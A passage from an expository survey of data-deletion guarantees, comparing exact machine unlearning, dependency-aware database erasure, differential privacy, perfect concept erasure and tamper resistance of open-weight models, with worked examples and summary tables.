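Removing an entire category is even harder. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) starts with an ordinary image classifier that had to be completely retrained to forget one class. Splitting the training data into random shards would hardly help, because nearly all of them would contain examples of the class. The developer would have to put related records in the same shard beforehand, and so guess what people will later want to delete.

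Exact unlearning also doesn't remove what a model learns from copies that nobody asked to delete. Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained the model, which meets the definition of exact unlearning, but the model still completed 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

When a developer filters out near-duplicates before training, exact unlearning of one record can require adding another. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) studied a rule that excludes any record similar to an earlier one. Suppose record b is a near-copy of record a, so the developer trains only on a. If a's owner withdraws it, exact unlearning requires the developer to add b, because b would have been in the training data had a never existed. The model then learns much the same content from b.

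Deleting a record that was excluded from training can have a similar effect. Under the rule, an excluded record still blocks later ones that resemble it, so deleting it may let one of them in. Jayraj and colleagues tested this on 1,001 records from AskUbuntu, a question-and-answer site, at 51 similarity thresholds for counting two records as duplicates. At 13 of the thresholds, deleting an excluded record brought another into the training set.

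The developer therefore has to keep some excluded data to honour later deletions. It can discard a record with four earlier matches if it promises to handle at most three deletions, because at least one match will always remain. If it promises to handle four, it might need the record. Jayraj and colleagues constructed a case in which the service had to keep none of the excluded candidates' private details under one limit on deletions, but all of them when the limit was raised by one. That case is extreme, but it shows that promising to handle more deletions can require a company to store more data.

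### Inferring no more than before

Databases need a different version of "as if never stored", because people can read the remaining cells directly. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, require that a reader can infer no more about a deleted value than before it was entered. Their method starts from a list of known dependencies between cells. After the deletion, every dependency that bears on the value must be one that already applied when the value was entered.

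In their example, a table holds names, cities and telephone area codes, and a rule says that people in Irvine, California, have area code 714 or 949. Alice enters her area code first and her city, Irvine, later. If she then deletes only the area code, a reader can use the city to narrow it to two possibilities. Nobody could do that before she entered the area code, because her city wasn't in the table yet, so the city must be deleted too. If she had entered the city first, the same inference would already have been possible before she entered the area code, and the city could stay.

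A model retrained without Alice's area code would still learn her city in both cases, because she gave the city separately. The database rule is therefore stricter about evidence that arrived after the deleted value. But it covers only the listed dependencies, whereas retraining removes every effect of the deleted record, including effects nobody knew about.

Neither guarantee requires removing evidence that predates the removed information. If the company had recorded employee 5's level before the pay band, the database rule would allow the level to stay, and the band would remain easy to infer.

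Finding the smallest set of extra cells to delete is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem was manageable in five test databases, where the dependencies formed no loops. The table shows the average number of extra cells deleted for each cell requested for deletion. The two comparison methods ignore the order in which people entered the data.

| Data | Dependency rules | Database rule | Break every dependency | Delete every dependent cell |
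|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 11 | 0.29 | 321.1 | 837.2 |
| Tax records | 10 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 6.93 |
| Campus sensors | 5 | 5.43 | 1,021.8 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference papers | 3 | 3.78 | 74.5 | 815.0 |
| Customers and orders | 6 | 17.63 | 722.2 | 722.2 |

The savings are large, but partly because the method aims for less than the comparison methods, which also block inferences that were possible beforehand. The lists of rules are also short. The eleven rules for Twitter can cover links between locations and counts of likes, but not everything a language model could infer from the posts themselves.

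In their later paper, Chakraborty and colleagues treat the unlisted dependencies as a separate term:

total leakage ≤ leakage through listed dependencies + leakage through unlisted ones

The database can control the first term on the right but can only estimate the second or report it as a remaining risk. Both can change after the deletion, since new rows may turn a weak pattern into a reliable one, so a deletion that was safe when it was made may later need further work.

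### Blank cells that reveal the answer

Extra deletions can also reveal what they were meant to hide. If the Irvine rule is the only one on the list, the system deletes the city along with the area code only for people who live in Irvine. A reader who knows this and sees that both of Alice's cells are blank can conclude that she lives in Irvine and has area code 714 or 949, which deleting the city was meant to prevent.

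In the salary table, blanking out team and title could similarly reveal that the band is B3 or higher. If there are eight equally likely bands, that leaves six possibilities. Leaving team and title in place reveals even more, because only B1 and B2 remain. On average, the pattern of deletions reveals 0.81 bits about the band.

A system can avoid this by deleting the same cells whatever the hidden value is. In the Irvine example, it would delete the city of everyone who asks to delete an area code, even where this isn't necessary. It could also add decoy deletions. Chakraborty and colleagues classify their 2025 method as controlling only what readers can infer from the remaining data. They found hardly any work that controls what readers can infer from both the remaining data and the pattern of deletions.

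One proposed guarantee limits how far the remaining data and the pattern of deletions can shift a reader's beliefs. A reader who was already 90% sure of someone's salary from other sources may stay 90% sure, because the guarantee covers only what the database adds to that knowledge. The idea comes from differential privacy, which applies it to published statistics.

### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a database should reveal nothing about a person that people couldn't learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that no useful database can meet this standard.

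Her example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, but doesn't know that average. If a database publishes average heights by nationality, that person can work out Gross's height even if she isn't in the database, so deleting her record would make no difference.

The general proof works like an exclusive-or of two bits. To be useful, a release must contain something that readers couldn't predict. Let W be one such bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let S be a secret bit about some person. A hint states whether S and W are the same. Neither the hint nor W reveals anything about S alone, but a reader who has both can work out S. The full proof extends this to longer secrets and to releases that contain random noise, showing that for any useful release, some hint is useless alone but reveals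 a secret when combined with the release.

The theorem shows that no release is safe against every such hint, but it does not show that ordinary readers have one. Such a hint may have to come from someone who already knows the secret, though the hint about Gross is the kind of thing a friend might know. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) draws the practical lesson that people always have some outside knowledge about each other, and that a release that tells them nothing new is useless.

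Differential privacy therefore limits only the effect of including a person's data. A randomised procedure K is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing a record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. The release is therefore almost what it would have been if the record had never been stored, and it needs no further work when someone asks for their record to be removed.

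The usual method for publishing a count adds random noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published number is off by ten on average. That hardly matters for a count of 50,000, but it makes a count of eight useless.

Even under differential privacy, someone can still infer a deleted value from other people's data. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) emphasises that Dwork explicitly denied that her definition prevents this. A large company could publish a differentially private table of average pay at each level, and anyone who knew employee 5's level could still estimate the deleted salary.

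### Twenty copies under differential privacy

Differential privacy with parameter ε protects one record at a time. If c records hold the same content, removing them all can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(cε). Dwork considered this tolerable for small groups and expected the protection to disappear for large ones, because statistics are supposed to reveal facts about large groups.

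The same arithmetic applies to copies of a single target. The table uses ε = 0.1 and a reader who starts out 50% sure that the target is in the data:

| Records that hold the target | Largest change in probability | Reader's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 times | 52% |
| 5 | 1.65 times | 62% |
| 10 | 2.72 times | 73% |
| 20 | 7.39 times | 88% |
| 50 | 148 times | 99% |

For content in 20 records, the bound is e², or about 7.4. This is an upper limit, and a particular release may reveal much less. But a company that wants to give the target the same protection as a single record has to lower ε to 0.005, which increases the noise in a count from an average of 10 to 200.

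A company also has to know that there are 20 copies. It can count all of one customer's records as a single unit, which solves the problem when the copies belong to that customer. This doesn't help when other people have repeated the information, and paraphrases are hard to count.

Dependence between records can weaken a privacy guarantee even without copies. *On the Inherent Privacy Amplification of Missing Data* (2026) gives a small example with two records. Both entries are missing if the first person's value is 0 and present if it is 1. An analyst publishes the number of entries present, with enough noise to hide a change of one. But changing the first person's value from 0 to 1 changes the count from zero to two, so the bound is e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. The pattern of missing entries reveals the value, as the blank cells did in Alice's record.

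### Complete independence from the target

None of these guarantees requires the target itself to become unrecoverable. The strongest condition for that is statistical independence, which means that what remains carries no information about the target. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by Chowdhury and colleagues, examines how much other information can survive under this condition.

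Let X be the original representation, A the concept to erase and Z the erased version. If Z is independent of A, then

I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A) = I(Z;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

The first step holds because the eraser computes Z from X alone, so A adds no information about Z once X is known. The second step uses I(Z;A) = 0. Z can therefore retain at most H(X|A) bits of information about X, which is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept A is known.

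For example, there might be eight equally likely words, four male and four female: king, father, brother, uncle, queen, mother, sister and aunt. Identifying one takes three bits. Someone who knows the gender has four words left to choose from, so H(X|A) is two bits. An eraser can reach this limit by merging each male word with its female counterpart, as in "king or queen" and "father or mother". The result identifies one of four pairs, which is two bits, and contains no information about gender.

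Chowdhury and colleagues assume finitely many representations and concept groups, with more representations than groups. They also assume that each representation belongs to only one group, as these words do, and that the eraser doesn't see the concept label. They argue that the limit can't be reached unless every group has the same set of probabilities, in any order, as happens with four equally likely words on each side.

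That restriction applies only to erasers that always give the same output for a given word. With six male words and two female ones, all equally likely, the limit is 2.19 bits. A randomized eraser reaches this limit by giving each male word its own code from 1 to 6, one female word a random code from 1 to 3, and the other a random code from 4 to 6. Each code is then equally likely for male and female words.

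In theory, perfectly erasing a concept with two values never has to lose more than one bit of information, yet the non-linear erasers tested on biographies made the representations much less useful for predicting professions. One reason is that finding an ideal eraser requires the exact probabilities of all the representations. Chowdhury and colleagues could reach the limit with artificial data where the groups matched, but for real embeddings they had to estimate the probabilities from samples.

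Another reason is that bits don't measure usefulness. Pairing "king" with "aunt" and "uncle" with "queen" also keeps two bits, but the pairs no longer mean anything.

Pairing "king" with "aunt" is also less safe than pairing it with "queen". A reader who knows from the context that the word is a royal title, and sees the code for "king or aunt", learns that the word is male. With "king or queen", the same reader learns nothing about gender. Both codes are perfectly independent of gender, but a reader can still infer it by combining a code with other information, as with the chest tubes in the shared X-rays. To prevent this, the erased version and the other information would have to be independent of gender when taken together.

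### Making recovery expensive

Developers of open-weight models often want a more practical guarantee that an attacker would need a lot of fine-tuning to restore a removed ability. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that independence does not provide this guarantee. Zero mutual information at release sets no useful minimum on how long relearning takes.

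They proved that two measures can both be zero in a model that recovers in a single training step. One is the information the model's weights carry about the excluded training data, and the other is the information its representations carry about the right answers.

A model with one weight, a, is enough to show why. Its input x is 1 or −1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs a·x. If a is zero, the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. One training step can raise a to 1 and make every answer right, because the input already contained the answer and only the connection from input to output was missing.

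Two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. A score based only on information is the same for both, so it can't show which one relearns faster. Rosati and colleagues also show that the order of the training data can change the speed of relearning while the information in the weights stays the same.

They then examined the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Changes that took little compute and left each model's outputs the same could make the filtered model relearn about as fast as the unfiltered one, or make the unfiltered model relearn more slowly than the filtered one. The original difference in relearning speed is therefore not clear evidence that missing information slowed the attack.

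Rosati and colleagues at one point call the resistance an artifact, which goes further than their evidence. Their runs lasted 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the questions used for training, but on new questions it reached 54% and the unfiltered model reached 60%. That gap is uncertain because there were only three runs of each model. Elsewhere, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and accept that filtering may still slow an attack.

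Other evidence for filtering still holds, such as the filtered models' failure to regain any biology from unrelated text. However fast a model learns, it can't recover a fact that is in neither its weights nor the new text. Removing all information about a skill is a much weaker safeguard if the model can rebuild that skill from what it still knows.

A proof that recovery is slow would have to cover the fastest attack available, including any quick preparation of the model beforehand. Existing proofs depend on assumptions about how the attacker trains the model. In practice, developers try the strongest attacks they know and report the resources each one needed. Like all recovery tests, this can't rule out a faster attack that they didn't try.

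| Guarantee | What it assumes about other encodings | How to check it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored bytes are gone | There are none, or they don't matter | Inspect the disks, caches and logs | Clean-up work and some delay |
| The model is as if it had never seen the item | They may stay, and the model may learn the target from them | Audit the training data and the retraining | Retraining some or all of the model, and possibly lower accuracy |
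| Readers can infer no more than before the value was entered | The list of dependencies is complete, and older evidence may stay | Compare the dependencies before entry and after deletion | About 0.3 to 18 extra cells per deletion in tests, and more to hide the pattern |
| Differential privacy | The number of records with the target is small and known | Check the proof and the code | Noise, which must grow with the number of copies |
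| What remains is independent of the target | The reader has no outside information to combine with it | Prove it from known probabilities; with samples, probes can find failures but not rule them out | At least the information that the data carried about the target, and usually much more |
| Recovery is expensive | The attacker can't easily obtain the missing content elsewhere | Try the strongest known attacks | Repeated testing, with no general proof |
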